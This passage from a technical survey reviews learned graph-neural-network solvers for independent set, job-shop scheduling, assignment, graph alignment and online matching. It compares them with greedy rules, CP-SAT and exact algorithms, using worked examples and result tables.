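In *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse…*, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) answered that such sparse graphs naturally suit greedy rules, and that their GCN was only a basic example. With a different GNN layer and a higher penalty for invalid choices, they reached about 94.7% of a theoretical upper bound on graphs with three neighbours per node, similar to greedy. A small gap with greedy remained on graphs with five neighbours per node. After they simplified the final validity check, the total running time grew roughly as n^0.8, compared with n^1.15 for greedy.

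The improved results weaken the original criticism, but matching a greedy rule is not much of a reason to use a neural network. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had already pointed out that simulated annealing, a standard heuristic, reaches about 98.4% of the same bound. The smaller exponent isn't strong evidence either, because it doesn't determine which program is faster at a given size. Growth slower than n also can't continue indefinitely, since just reading the graph takes time proportional to n.

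Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, tested the argument about sparse graphs more broadly, though not with Schuetz and colleagues' solver. They trained each learned solver on 4,000 random graphs and tested it on new graphs from the same generator. The networks did worse on denser graphs. On graphs with 1,000 nodes, LwD's sets were 1.5% smaller than KaMIS's when nodes averaged 10 neighbours, and 4.1% smaller when they averaged 100. KaMIS used a single processor thread.

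They also improved the solutions of several solvers with the same local search, which makes it possible to compare the networks directly with the greedy rule. These are the average set sizes:

| Source of the first solution | 1,000 nodes, 30 neighbours | 1,000 nodes, 100 neighbours | 3,000 nodes, 30 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 152.75 | 60.75 | 456.12 |
| LTFT (picks one node at a time) | 151.38 | 61.88 | 454.38 |
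| DIFUSCO | 150.62 | 57.88 | 442.75 |
| LwD | 158.62 | 64.12 | 474.00 |
| KaMIS (uses its own search) | 163.75 | 66.63 | 493.13 |

DIFUSCO's network did worse than the greedy rule on all three kinds of graph, and LTFT's did about as well as the rule. Only LwD did clearly better, which fits what Böther and colleagues found when they removed its network.

LTFT's choices explain its results. On most of the denser random graphs, it picked a node with the fewest remaining neighbours in more than 85% of its steps, so it had largely learned the greedy rule. For solvers that don't build their sets one node at a time, Wu and colleagues removed the nodes of each finished set in greedy order and checked at each step whether the greedy rule could have made the same choice. The sets from KaMIS and LwD often departed from the greedy rule in the first third of the steps and mostly followed it after that.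 Wu and colleagues therefore suggest using a network to choose a small first group of nodes and a greedy rule to complete the set.

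## Scheduling: results on job shops

In the TSP, the distance between two cities is a good guide to whether a tour should join them. The nearest equivalent in a job shop is a priority dispatching rule, a short formula that ranks the waiting operations to decide which runs next. "Shortest processing time" picks the quickest operation, and "most operations remaining" picks the job with the most steps still to do. According to *Learning to Schedule Job-Shop Problems* (Park, Chun and colleagues, 2021), most industries rely on such rules more than on other optimization methods because the rules are simple and fast. Many learned schedulers keep this procedure and replace the formula with a network.

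### How a learned dispatcher works

In the earlier example, job A needs three hours on the lathe and then two on the drill, while job B needs two on the drill and then four on the lathe. If A goes first on the lathe, it runs there from hour 0 to 3 and B follows from 3 to 7. The drill handles B from 0 to 2 and A from 3 to 5, so the makespan is 7 hours. If B goes first on the lathe, it runs there from 2 to 6 and A follows from 6 to 9. A's drilling then ends at 11, so the makespan is 11 hours.

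Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network called L2D to make these decisions one at a time. Each operation is a node with two numbers. The first shows whether the operation is already scheduled, and the second is the earliest time it could finish if its job never had to wait for a machine again. At the start, these times are 3 and 5 for A's two operations and 2 and 6 for B's.

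At each step, the network chooses a job, and the program puts that job's next operation into the earliest slot where it fits. The largest finishing time in the graph gives the makespan a lower bound, which starts at 6. The reward for a step is minus the increase in this bound, so the rewards add up to 6 minus the final makespan, which is −1 for the good schedule and −5 for the bad one.

Suppose the network schedules B's drilling first, which leaves the bound at 6. If it then gives the lathe to A, the bound stays at 6, then rises to 7 when B follows on the lathe. If it gives the lathe to B first, the bound also stays at 6, so the mistake brings no immediate penalty. The penalty of −5 comes one step later, when A has to wait until hour 6, so training has to link it to the earlier choice.

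L2D's network is a graph isomorphism network with two rounds of message passing. A second, small network scores each available operation from that operation's vector and the average of all the vectors, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each shop size with PPO, using 10,000 rounds of four random instances each. After training, L2D always picks the most probable operation.

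To keep the graph small, L2D leaves out the undecided arcs between operations that share a machine and adds an arc only once it has fixed their order. In the example, when the network has to choose between A and B for the lathe, no arc joins the two operations and neither node's numbers identify its machine, so the network's input does not show that they compete. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Guided Improvement Heuristic for Job Shop Scheduling* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) attributes L2D's relatively large gaps to this kind of missing information.

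### Simple rules were stronger than they looked

The standard test is a set of 80 instances, ten at each of eight sizes, that Éric Taillard published in 1993. Zhang and colleagues reported that L2D beat four dispatching rules at every size. Corsini, Porrello and colleagues wrote their own versions of three of these rules for *Self-Labeling the Job Shop Scheduling Problem* (2024) and got very different results. The table shows gaps to the best known makespan, and each size lists jobs before machines. CP-SAT is the constraint-programming solver in OR-Tools.

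| Size | L2D | Most operations remaining, Zhang's version | Most operations remaining, Corsini's version | CP-SAT, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 26.0% | 45.0% | 20.4% | 0.1% |
| 20 × 20 | 31.6% | 42.8% | 22.9% | 0.7% |
| 30 × 20 | 33.6% | 48.2% | 26.8% | 2.8% |
| 50 × 20 | 26.5% | 37.9% | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 13.6% | 20.2% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| All eight sizes | 27.1% | 39.7% | 20.1% | 2.0% |

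In Corsini and colleagues' version, the rule beats L2D at every size. They suspect the difference comes from how Zhang and colleagues coded the rules, but don't specify what was different.

One possible explanation is that the rule chooses from different sets of operations. In L2D's procedure, a rule may pick any operation whose predecessor is already in the schedule, even if a machine then stands idle waiting for it. Under the rule "fewest operations remaining", once B's drilling is in the schedule, B has one operation left and A has two, so B goes on the lathe first and the makespan is 11. Park and colleagues' simulator never leaves a machine idle while a job is waiting for it, so it would start A on the lathe at hour 0, and the same rule would give a makespan of 7.

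Park and colleagues' results also suggest that a good simple rule has a gap of about 20% on Taillard's instances. Corsini and colleagues estimate from Park and colleagues' charts that Park's network had a gap of 19.5%, and the best simple rule was within 0.1 percentage points of it. The rules' running times also differ between implementations, with 100 × 20 instances taking about 17 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' code and 0.2 seconds in Corsini and colleagues'.

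L2D was also far from optimal on very small shops. On random instances with six jobs and six machines, its makespans were 17.7% longer than the optimal ones, which OR-Tools found for every instance.

### Better dispatchers and learned improvement

Park and colleagues gave their network more information than L2D has. Their network keeps the arcs between operations that share a machine, and it uses separate transformations for messages from the previous operation in the job, the next one, and those competing for the same machine. The node features include processing time, waiting time and the number of remaining operations. At each moment, the reward is minus the number of waiting jobs, so a poor choice lowers the reward as soon as jobs start to queue.

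The network trained only on shops with five to nine machines and at most nine jobs. On new instances of that kind, its average gap was 14.7%. Across seven benchmark collections, with up to 100 jobs and 20 machines, its average gaps ranged from 12.6% to 20.9%. It was no better than the best simple rule on two of the seven, including Taillard's, but its results were more consistent. The rule "most operations remaining" generally did well but did much worse on one collection, where the network still beat every rule. Such consistency is useful to a factory that doesn't know in advance which rule will suit its orders.

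L2S, a method by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, instead starts from a complete schedule and improves it. It uses the critical path, the chain of operations that determines the makespan. In the 11-hour schedule, this chain is B's drilling, B's lathe work, A's lathe work and A's drilling. Shortening the schedule requires reordering consecutive operations on the same machine along this chain. Here the only candidates are the two lathe operations, and swapping them gives the seven-hour schedule.

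Larger schedules have many possible swaps. A conventional local search evaluates each one and usually takes the swap that gives the largest immediate improvement. L2S's network instead picks a swap directly from the graph, without evaluating the alternatives. The graph describes a complete schedule, so every arc is decided and L2D's problem of missing arcs doesn't arise. The reward counts only improvements on the best schedule found so far, so the network can learn to accept a temporarily worse schedule. On Taillard's instances, the gap was 12.2% after 500 swaps and 7.4% after 5,000.

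Corsini and colleagues got nearly the same quality by returning to building schedules from scratch. They trained their network with SLIM, the self-improvement method mentioned earlier, using 256 sampled schedules per training instance. Two graph-attention layers encode the operations, and a decoder picks the next job using 11 handwritten features, such as how long the job would leave its next machine idle. Training took about 120 hours on 30,000 random instances with 10 to 20 jobs. The table also includes a second collection by Demirkol, which is harder for all of these methods.

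| Method | Taillard | Demirkol |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple rule, one run | 19.5% | 29.4% |
| Best simple rule, best of 128 randomized runs | 14.5% | 20.4% |
| SLIM, greedy | 13.4% | 20.3% |
| SLIM, best of 128 samples | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| SLIM, best of 512 samples | 7.8% | 13.1% |
| L2S, 5,000 swaps | 7.4% | not tested |
| Gurobi, one hour | 8.4% | 14.6% |
| CP-SAT, one hour | 2.0% | 3.5% |

A single greedy schedule from SLIM is barely better than the best of 128 randomized runs of a simple rule. But with 128 attempts each, SLIM is ahead by about six percentage points on both collections, so its network clearly helps. SLIM is also fast, sampling 512 schedules in less than a second on medium-sized shops and in about 10 seconds at 100 × 20. L2S with 5,000 swaps takes more than 70 seconds even on small shops that SLIM finishes in half a second.

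Corsini and colleagues emphasize that SLIM beats Gurobi on the larger shops, but Gurobi, with the formulation they used, is a weak baseline for job shops. CP-SAT's gap was about a quarter of Gurobi's on both collections in the same time.

The same network learned faster and ended up producing better schedules when trained with SLIM than with PPO. SLIM evaluates only finished schedules. The paper tentatively suggests that PPO did worse because rewards for partial schedules can mislead the network, as in the lathe example, where the wrong choice caused no delay at first.

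### How much the graph contributes

Corsini and colleagues tested this by replacing all the attention layers in the encoder and decoder with ordinary layers that process each operation or job separately. With 128 samples, the gap rose from 8.4% to 9.5% on Taillard's instances and from 14.0% to 14.9% on Demirkol's. SLIM without message passing was still far better than L2D, so most of its advantage comes from other parts of the method, such as the features, the training and the sampling.

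Ariño Fernández (2025) reached a similar result in a bachelor's thesis, *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks*. The thesis introduces JobShopLib, a library for building and training dispatchers. Users can change the graph, the node features, the reward and the definition of which operations are available at each moment. Ariño Fernández used the library to train several dispatchers to imitate optimal schedules. One used only the features of individual operations, yet it beat several published graph-based dispatchers. Another, which used a graph network, came very close to the state of the art on large shops.

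The graph may still help, since the graph network was the better of the two in Corsini and colleagues' test. But handwritten features already contain much of the information that message passing would otherwise have to compute, such as how much work a job has left. If a paper changes both the features and the network, its results don't show whether the graph caused the improvement.

### Larger shops and other ratios of jobs to machines

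A small gap at 100 × 20 is weak evidence that a learned dispatcher transfers well to large shops, because shops with many jobs per machine tend to be easier. If 100 jobs all need the same machine, it rarely has to stand idle, so many different orders give a makespan close to the machine's total workload. SLIM's gap with 512 samples fell from 9.0% at 20 × 20, the largest size it trained on, to 2.1% at 100 × 20, but the gap of the "most operations remaining" rule also fell, from 22.9% to 8.7%.

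The ratio also matters in the other direction. SLIM's largest gap on Taillard's instances, 12.7%, was at 30 × 20, which has only 1.5 jobs per machine but is larger than any training instance. Park and colleagues' network was 4.4 percentage points behind the best simple rule at 30 × 20 and 2.7 points behind at 50 × 20, but ahead of the rules at every other size tested. Its training instances had between 1 and 1.8 jobs per machine, so the ratio at 30 × 20 was within the training range, and an unfamiliar ratio cannot be the whole explanation.

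The L2D results measure transfer more directly, because Zhang and colleagues tested networks trained at two sizes on the same large shops. At 100 × 20, the network trained on 30 × 20 had a gap of 13.6%, and the one trained on 20 × 20 had a gap of 16.6%. Training on the smaller shops therefore widened the gap by a moderate three percentage points.

CP-SAT's gap after an hour instead grew with instance size, from 0.1% at 15 × 15 to 3.9% at 100 × 20, where SLIM did better in about 10 seconds. Corsini and colleagues then generated 80 larger shops, with 200 or 500 jobs and 20 or 40 machines. SLIM beat CP-SAT on 73 of them. Its makespans were only about 0.2% to 1.6% shorter on average, but it took between half a minute and six minutes, compared with an hour for CP-SAT.

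This is the best result for a learned solver on ordinary job shops, but the comparison leaves out two important baselines, tabu search and a simple rule. Tabu search is a local search that temporarily forbids undoing recent changes. Corsini and colleagues acknowledge that the best tabu searches generally beat learned dispatchers and find good schedules within minutes, but they did not run one on the 80 large shops. A simple rule might also come close to CP-SAT when there are 25 jobs per machine.

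### Flexible job shops

In a flexible job shop, several machines can perform the same operation, possibly at different speeds, so the solver has to assign each operation to a machine as well as put the operations in order. A common representation is a heterogeneous graph with separate types of nodes for operations and machines. Each edge joins an operation to a machine that can perform it and stores the processing time for that pair. In 2022, Song and colleagues introduced a dispatcher that uses such a graph, and its network chooses an operation and a machine together.

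Li, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning-Guided Rolling Horizon Optimization for Long-Horizon Flexible Job-Shop Scheduling* that learned solvers for flexible job shops typically handle fewer than 200 operations. Their method, L-RHO, is for much longer schedules and leaves most of the scheduling to a classical solver. It builds on rolling-horizon optimization, which plans a limited window of operations, carries out the first part of the plan, moves the window forward and plans again. If the window covers 80 operations and the shop carries out 30 before replanning, the next window contains 50 operations that were already planned and 30 new ones.

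The overlap prevents short-sighted decisions at the end of each window, but it makes the solver repeat a lot of work. Many of the 50 operations will stay on the same machine anyway. L-RHO's network predicts which ones, and the program fixes those assignments to give the solver a smaller problem. The solver can still change the order and starting times.

To create training labels, Li and colleagues solve each full window one or more times and pick the solution that keeps the most operations on their old machines. The network then learns to recognize those operations. The schedule may get worse if the network wrongly fixes an operation that should move, while leaving an operation free that could have stayed only makes the solver take longer. Li and colleagues report that L-RHO cut solving time by up to 54% compared with the ordinary rolling horizon and also improved the schedules. The network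 is simple, with ordinary layers and an average over all operations and machines instead of message passing. Adding attention did not significantly improve the results.

Feng and colleagues tested L-RHO in FrontierCO, along with MPGN, a graph network that builds schedules and learns from reward. The easy set has 60 flexible job shops with 10 to 20 machines, and the hard set has larger ones with 20 to 60 machines. The classical solver is CPLEX, using constraint programming. In Self-Refine, a language model writes a conventional program and then improves it. The table shows average primal gaps and typical times per instance.

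| Solver | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX | 0.00%, 702 s | 0.01%, 3,600 s |
| MPGN | 12.78%, 9 s | 1.50%, 69 s |
| L-RHO | 27.20%, 21 s | 1.03%, 58 s |
| Self-Refine | 6.66%, 3,600 s | 1.14%, 3,600 s |

On the hard set, L-RHO took about a minute to produce schedules about 1% longer than the best known ones, while CPLEX used its full hour. For a planner who needs a schedule soon, this is one of the most favourable results for a learned solver in the benchmark. But the table doesn't show how good CPLEX's schedules were after one minute.

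Surprisingly, the learned solvers did much better on the hard set. One possible reason is that nobody knows the optimal schedules for many of these instances. If the best known schedules are much longer than optimal, a 1% gap to them understates the distance from the optimum. It's also possible that a large choice of machines makes it easy to spread the work evenly, so that many schedules are nearly optimal. Proven lower bounds on the makespan would help show which explanation is right.

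On the easy set, L-RHO's primal gap of 27.20% equals a usual gap of about 37%. L-RHO is designed for long schedules, and some of these shops have only ten jobs. CPLEX can often schedule a shop that small all at once, so dividing it into windows may reduce quality without saving much time.

### New orders, breakdowns and real factories

All the results above, apart from some of Li and colleagues' tests, assume that the whole problem is known in advance and that nothing goes wrong. In a dynamic job shop, as Smit and colleagues define it, new jobs arrive unpredictably, customers cancel orders, machines break down, and operations take longer or shorter than planned. Because of these changes, an optimal schedule may be out of date soon after the shift begins.

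Speed is the best argument for a learned dispatcher, although simple rules are even faster. L2D took about 28 seconds to schedule the 2,000 operations of a 100 × 20 instance, or 14 milliseconds per decision, which is easily fast enough to choose the next operation each time a machine becomes free. If the plan will change again in ten minutes, a fast decision may matter more than cutting the last few percent from the makespan.

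There is little evidence for using these solvers when shop conditions change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that L2D could handle new orders and breakdowns by adding or removing nodes and arcs, but they left the experiments for later. Park and colleagues also argue that changing conditions call for fast dispatchers, but they test only on fixed instances. L-RHO has been tested more realistically. Li and colleagues simulated uncertain processing times and machine breakdowns, and they report that it works well when orders arrive over time. A rolling horizon suits such conditions because it already replans regularly.

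A convincing test would run a learned dispatcher, several well-coded simple rules, and CP-SAT on the same simulated arrivals and breakdowns, with CP-SAT limited to a few seconds for each replan. Corsini and colleagues gave CP-SAT an hour per instance, so their results show how good its schedules can be but not how well it would work as a dispatcher.

None of these studies reports a trial in a working factory. Li and colleagues come closest, as they also test on a real-world dataset. Two of Park's co-authors work at Samsung Electronics, but their study uses only simulated shops and public benchmarks. Park and colleagues list practical constraints that their method doesn't yet cover, including machines that process several jobs as a batch and limits on how long a job may wait between operations.

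## Matching: results on assignment, graph alignment and online pairing

The Hungarian algorithm solves offline assignment exactly, so a network can only improve on its speed. Learned solvers have more room to improve on existing methods in graph alignment, which is NP-hard, and in online matching, where later arrivals are unknown.

### Predicting an assignment

*GLAN* (2022) builds a bipartite graph from the cost table and trains a GNN to predict which edges belong to the optimal assignment. *Towards Deep Learning-Based Linear Assignment Problem Solvers for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) compared GLAN with another GNN and a convolutional network. On cost tables of random shapes, GLAN did best of the three, matching 74.0% of the objects correctly, and the other GNN did poorly. GLAN's accuracy fell to 71.8% after post-processing.

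If GLAN's errors were independent, it would match all ten objects in a ten-object assignment correctly only about 5% of the time, whereas an exact solver always would. A wrong match may add little to the assignment cost, but there is no reason to accept one when an exact solver can finish in time.

Another approach is to train a network to carry out the steps of a matching algorithm. *Neural Bipartite Matching* (Georgiev and Liò, 2020) does this for the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm, which can find the largest possible number of pairs. Suppose driver 1 can reach riders A and B, driver 2 can reach only A, and the algorithm has already paired driver 1 with A. It can use the path 2–A–1–B to add a pair by giving A to driver 2 and moving driver 1 to B. The algorithm repeats this until no such path exists.

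Several paths may be equally good, which makes it hard to define the correct output for the network. Georgiev and Liò therefore put random weights on the edges and trained the network to find the shortest path, using 300 graphs with eight nodes on each side. They then measured how often it produced a maximum matching on larger graphs.

| Network | 8 per side | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
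| Basic GNN, stops after one failed search | 97% | 90% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Basic GNN, stops after five failed searches | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| PNA, a GNN that combines messages in several ways | 99.4% | 50.0% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

PNA was nearly perfect at the training size but failed at eight times that size. It combines messages in several ways, including taking their standard deviation. Without the standard deviation, and with extra training data, PNA scored at least 99.8% at every size.

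The larger graphs may also have been easier. Each possible edge existed with probability 1/4, so a node had an average of two possible partners in the smallest graphs and 16 in the largest. More partners mean more paths to find, which could explain why even the version that stopped after one failed search scored 100% at the largest size.

*Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (He and Vitercik, 2025) applies the same idea to NP-hard covering problems, where the algorithm to imitate is only approximate. In weighted vertex cover, the chosen nodes must touch every edge and weigh as little as possible in total. The algorithm gradually raises a value on each edge and selects a node when the values on its edges add up to its weight. The finished cover weighs at most twice the optimum. The GNN passes messages between nodes and edges in the same pattern. It learned from the algorithm's intermediate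 steps and from optimal covers of 1,000 graphs with 16 nodes each. The table shows the weight of the GNN's covers divided by the weight of the algorithm's, so lower is better.

| Training | 16 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's steps and optimal covers | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Algorithm's steps only | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Optimal covers only | 1.142 | 1.095 |
| Graph isomorphism network, optimal covers only | 0.987 | 1.116 |

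The intermediate steps kept the results stable on graphs 64 times larger, and the optimal covers let the network outperform the algorithm it imitated. It also did slightly better on other kinds of graph, such as planar ones. On the related hitting-set problem, though, its solutions were 2.7% heavier than the algorithm's at 1,024 nodes.

### Starting an exact solver from learned prices

A network can also reduce an exact solver's work without affecting its answer. The Hungarian algorithm keeps a number, called a dual value, for every driver and every rider, and the two values for a pair may not add up to more than the pair's cost. Each driver and rider appears exactly once in a complete assignment, so the sum of all the dual values is a lower bound on the cost of any such assignment.

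In the earlier example, driver 1 is two minutes from rider A and three from B, and driver 2 is four from A and nine from B. If the drivers have prices of 0 and 2 and the riders have prices of 2 and 3, no driver-rider pair has prices that add up to more than its travel time. The four prices add up to 7, which proves that the seven-minute assignment is optimal. The algorithm looks for an assignment that uses only pairs whose prices add up to exactly their travel time. If there is none, it adjusts the prices and tries again, so good starting prices save many rounds.

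*Faster Matchings via Learned Duals* (Dinitz, Im and colleagues, 2021) proposed learning one list of prices from past instances. The list may break some constraints on a new instance, so a quick repair step lowers prices where necessary, which at most triples their total distance from the optimal prices. For n nodes and m possible pairs, Dinitz and colleagues proved that the running time after the repair grows roughly as m√n times the total error, and is no worse than the Hungarian algorithm's usual mn.

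Bad prices therefore do little harm, but a speedup is guaranteed only if the total error is well below √n. For 10,000 nodes and whole-number costs, the average error per node must be well below 0.01. Dinitz and colleagues found the method significantly faster in practice, even with few training instances, so the guarantee is probably pessimistic.

A fixed list suits a company with the same drivers and similar demand every day, but it can't help when the rows of the cost table stand for different drivers each time. In *Learning-Augmented Scalable Linear Assignment Problem Optimization via Neural Dual Warm-Starts*, Yavlovich, Agbaria and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network that predicts each driver's price from a summary of that driver's costs and a few of the most promising riders. They didn't use a GNN because a network that keeps a vector for every edge runs out of memory at about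 2,000 drivers and 2,000 riders.

Each rider then gets the highest price the constraints allow, which is the minimum of cost minus driver price over all drivers. Driver prices of 0 and 2 give the riders prices of 2 and 3, the optimal prices above. Driver prices of 0 and 0 give the riders the same prices, but the total is only 5 and both exactly priced pairs involve driver 1, so the solver has more work to do. The prices are valid and the final assignment is optimal whatever the network predicts.

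Yavlovich and colleagues trained one network on about 1,700 artificial cost matrices with up to 3,072 rows. The network predicts prices for the Jonker–Volgenant algorithm, a successor to the Hungarian algorithm. The table shows how many times faster the algorithm ran with these prices than two standard implementations ran without them.

| Test instances | Against SciPy | Against LAP |
|---|---|---|
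| Independent random costs, 16,384 rows | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Random costs with groups of similar drivers, 16,384 rows | 2.25 | nearly 4.0 |
| Road distances in seven cities, 10,000 rows | 1.4–1.6 | 1.3–1.8 |
| Video tracking, at least 8,000 rows | about 2 | 1.25 |

These times include the network and all data transfers. The new method used a GPU and the standard programs didn't, but the hardware explains little of the gain, because the exact solver still took 93% of the new method's time on the largest tables with independent random costs. The prices let the solver settle 76% of the assignments in its fast first phase, compared with 26% without them.

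The road and tracking results are good evidence of transfer, because the network was trained on neither kind of data. But the predicted prices help only on very large instances. With 512 rows, the whole calculation took about five milliseconds and the predictions brought no reliable speedup, so a dispatcher with a few hundred drivers would not notice a difference.

### Aligning two graphs

Suppose two social networks have many of the same members under different usernames. Aligning them means pairing the accounts so that friends on one network are friends on the other as often as possible. In ordinary assignment, each pair has a fixed cost. Here, the value of pairing two accounts depends on how the solver pairs their friends. If A and B are the adjacency matrices of the two graphs, the task is to find the one-to-one pairing π that maximizes

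Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ B_{π(i)π(j)}

This is a quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard. It is called quadratic because each term depends on two choices, π(i) and π(j). The TSP is a special case in which one graph is a ring, the other is a map with distances, and the goal is to minimize the sum.

In 2017, Nowak and colleagues used a siamese network for graph alignment, passing both graphs through GNNs with the same weights. Each node gets a vector that describes its surroundings, and the score for a pair of nodes is the inner product of their vectors. Training data is easy to generate. A program copies a random graph, changes a few edges in the copy and shuffles the copy's nodes, so the correct pairing is known without solving a matching problem.

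The network in effect replaces the quadratic problem with an ordinary assignment problem over a table of pair scores. How well this works depends on the node vectors. If two nodes have identical surroundings, message passing gives them identical vectors, so their scores can't be used to tell which node belongs with which partner.

Turning the scores into a pairing takes another step. A softmax over each row may give two nodes the same favourite partner. Sinkhorn normalization avoids this by making all the scores positive, usually with an exponential, and then alternately dividing each row by its sum and each column by its sum. For example, suppose the positive scores are

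| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 1 |

Both a and b score higher with X than with Y. Dividing by the row sums gives a values of 0.89 for X and 0.11 for Y, and gives b 0.67 and 0.33. Dividing by the column sums then gives a 0.57 and 0.25, and b 0.43 and 0.75, so b now scores higher with Y. With more rounds, the values approach 2/3 and 1/3 for a, and 1/3 and 2/3 for b, where every row and column adds up to 1.

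The program can get closer to a strict pairing by lowering the temperature, the number that divides the scores before the exponential. Halving the temperature squares every entry in the table, which moves the final values from 2/3 and 1/3 to 0.8 and 0.2. Halving it again gives about 0.94 and 0.06. These steps are all smooth, so training can pass gradients through them, which it could not do with the Hungarian algorithm's all-or-nothing choices.

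*T-GAE* (2023) trains a graph autoencoder, a network that learns node vectors by reconstructing the graph from them, and compares several ways to pair the vectors into a definite matching at test time. An exact Hungarian step takes on the order of n³ operations, and a greedy version takes n². The two did about equally well on identical graphs, but the exact version was better when some edges differed, and its lead grew with the number of changes. Approximate nearest-neighbour matching took 95% less time than the greedy version but failed on altered graphs. The exact algorithm therefore remains useful in graph alignment, at least on small graphs, because it produces better matchings from unreliable scores.

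### Pairing before the later arrivals are known

Suppose a rider arrives who is worth 1.0 with driver A or 0.9 with driver B. With probability 0.8, another rider will arrive later who is worth 1.0 but can only go with A. A greedy dispatcher assigns A to the first rider and gets 1.0 in total. Assigning B gives 0.9 now and an expected 0.8 later, for an expected total of 1.7. B is the better choice whenever the probability that the later rider arrives is above 0.1.

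These totals are the values-to-go of the two choices, which assume that the dispatcher acts optimally afterwards. For a set S of free drivers and the t-th possible rider, who arrives with probability pₜ, the best expected total is

V(S, t) = (1 − pₜ) V(S, t+1) + pₜ max{ V(S, t+1), maxᵤ [wₜᵤ + V(S without u, t+1)] }

where wₜᵤ is the value of giving rider t to driver u, and u runs over the free drivers who can take the rider. The first term covers the case where the rider doesn't come. In the second, the dispatcher either turns the rider away or picks the best driver, counting both the immediate value and what the remaining drivers can still earn. Solving this exactly may require a value for every set of free drivers. Ten drivers have 1,024 such sets, and 100 drivers have more than 10³⁰.

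Researchers usually compare an online method with the best matching in hindsight, which even a perfect dispatcher can't always reach. In the example, the best matching in hindsight is worth 1.9 if the second rider comes and 1.0 if not. Always choosing B gets 1.9 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, for an average ratio of 0.98 to the best matching. The greedy choice averages 0.62.

Alomrani, Moravej and Khalil (2021), in *Deep Policies for Online Bipartite Matching*, trained networks for this task without giving them the arrival probabilities. They compared six designs, only one of them a GNN, on two kinds of random graph and on data from gMission, which assigns workers to tasks, and MovieLens, which has users' film ratings. Five of the networks learned from reward with REINFORCE on 20,000 training instances. The learned policies improved the matchings by 3% to 10% on average.

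One baseline was a greedy rule that rejects an arrival if its best edge is below a tuned threshold. It beat the plain greedy rule but did worse than the learned policies. No threshold would solve the example above, because the rule only ever picks the heaviest edge.

Most of the gains came when there were more arrivals than fixed nodes, so that waiting could lead to a better match. With 100 of each on uniform random graphs, the networks did about as well as greedy matching. The GNN was not generally the best design. On uniform random graphs and gMission, the best was an ordinary network that takes all the edge weights as input at once, helped by statistics such as the average weight each fixed node had been offered so far. On random graphs with a few highly connected nodes, the best network scored each fixed node separately, using similar statistics. The GNN was ahead on two of the MovieLens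 test sizes, where it was the only network that used information about the users.

The sixth network learned to imitate hindsight-optimal decisions and did worse than the best networks trained by reward. Alomrani and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and to the network's inability to recover from early mistakes. The labels may also be misleading. If the later rider in the example arrived with probability 0.3, A would be the best choice in hindsight in 70% of the training instances, and the network would learn to choose A. But B would be the better choice because its expected value would be higher, at 1.2 against 1.0.

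Alomrani and colleagues also tested transfer by training on graphs with 10 workers and 30 or 60 tasks, then testing on graphs with up to 100 workers and 200 tasks. The GNN and the network that scores each worker separately transferred well, especially when the ratio of tasks to workers was similar to that in training. The network that did best on ordinary gMission instances can't run with a different number of workers because its input has a fixed length.

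### MAGNOLIA and the case for local information

*MAGNOLIA* (Hayderi, Saberi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the dispatcher knows the graph and each rider's arrival probability, but not which riders will arrive. Its GNN predicts the value-to-go of every possible choice, and the program picks the one with the highest prediction. The training labels come from solving the formula above exactly, which is feasible only on tiny graphs, so all 2,000 training instances have 16 nodes. Unlike hindsight labels, these labels average over the possible futures.

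A rider's best match could in principle depend on drivers on the other side of the city, whereas a GNN with a few layers only uses information from nearby nodes. Hayderi and colleagues prove that for one family of graphs, local information is nearly enough. Suppose drivers and riders are points on a map, and a pair is possible only if they are at most r apart both east–west and north–south. The argument then goes as follows:

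1. Lay a grid of squares with side L over the map at a random position, and delete every edge that crosses a grid line. Any given edge crosses one with probability at most 2r/L, so if L = 20r, it survives with probability at least 0.9.
2. The optimal policy's expected total on the full map is a sum over edges: the probability that the policy uses the edge, times the edge's value. On the cut map, a dispatcher could copy that policy and skip any match whose edge is gone. On average over the grid's position, this keeps at least 90% of the total. The optimal policy for the cut map does at least as well, and deleting edges can't raise the total.
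3. The squares no longer affect one another, so the value of each depends only on the drivers and riders inside it. If r shrinks as the map gets denser, so that each node keeps a limited number of possible partners, the fullest square is likely to hold only on the order of log N of the N nodes.
4. Averaging the result over several random grids gives a good estimate with high probability.

This is a good reason to expect a GNN to work on very large maps, but a weaker one for a single city. If the longest pick-up is 1 km, the squares must be 20 km wide to keep 90% of the value, and one such square could contain most of the city. Hayderi and colleagues considered networks with at most six message-passing layers, which may be too few to carry information across a square that size. The proof also doesn't show that training will find the right function.

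In tests on 6,000 new instances from 12 graph types, including types absent from training, MAGNOLIA's average ratio to the hindsight optimum was consistently 2% to 5% higher than the best baseline's. The baselines included greedy rules and an approximation algorithm based on a linear program. MAGNOLIA's results stayed largely stable on graphs up to 18 times larger than the training graphs, except on one graph type, where the approximation algorithm's results also declined. MAGNOLIA's performance also fell the least when Hayderi and colleagues added random errors to the edge weights and arrival probabilities.

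Changing the ratio of riders to drivers hurt performance more than changing the size. A network trained with more drivers than riders did poorly when riders outnumbered drivers, and vice versa. Hayderi and colleagues trained one network for each situation and another to choose between them. The combination beat the greedy rules at every ratio tested, but the approximation algorithm did better once riders greatly outnumbered drivers.

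The ride-hailing instances use real street maps but not real trips. Hayderi and colleagues placed drivers and riders at random intersections and allowed a match between any two within a 15-minute drive of each other. One of their maps is Piedmont, a small town in California, where this rule probably allows nearly every match. The locality argument would then explain little of the result. Demand that follows rush hours and events would also be a harder test than random intersections and arrival probabilities.

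### When the planner can wait

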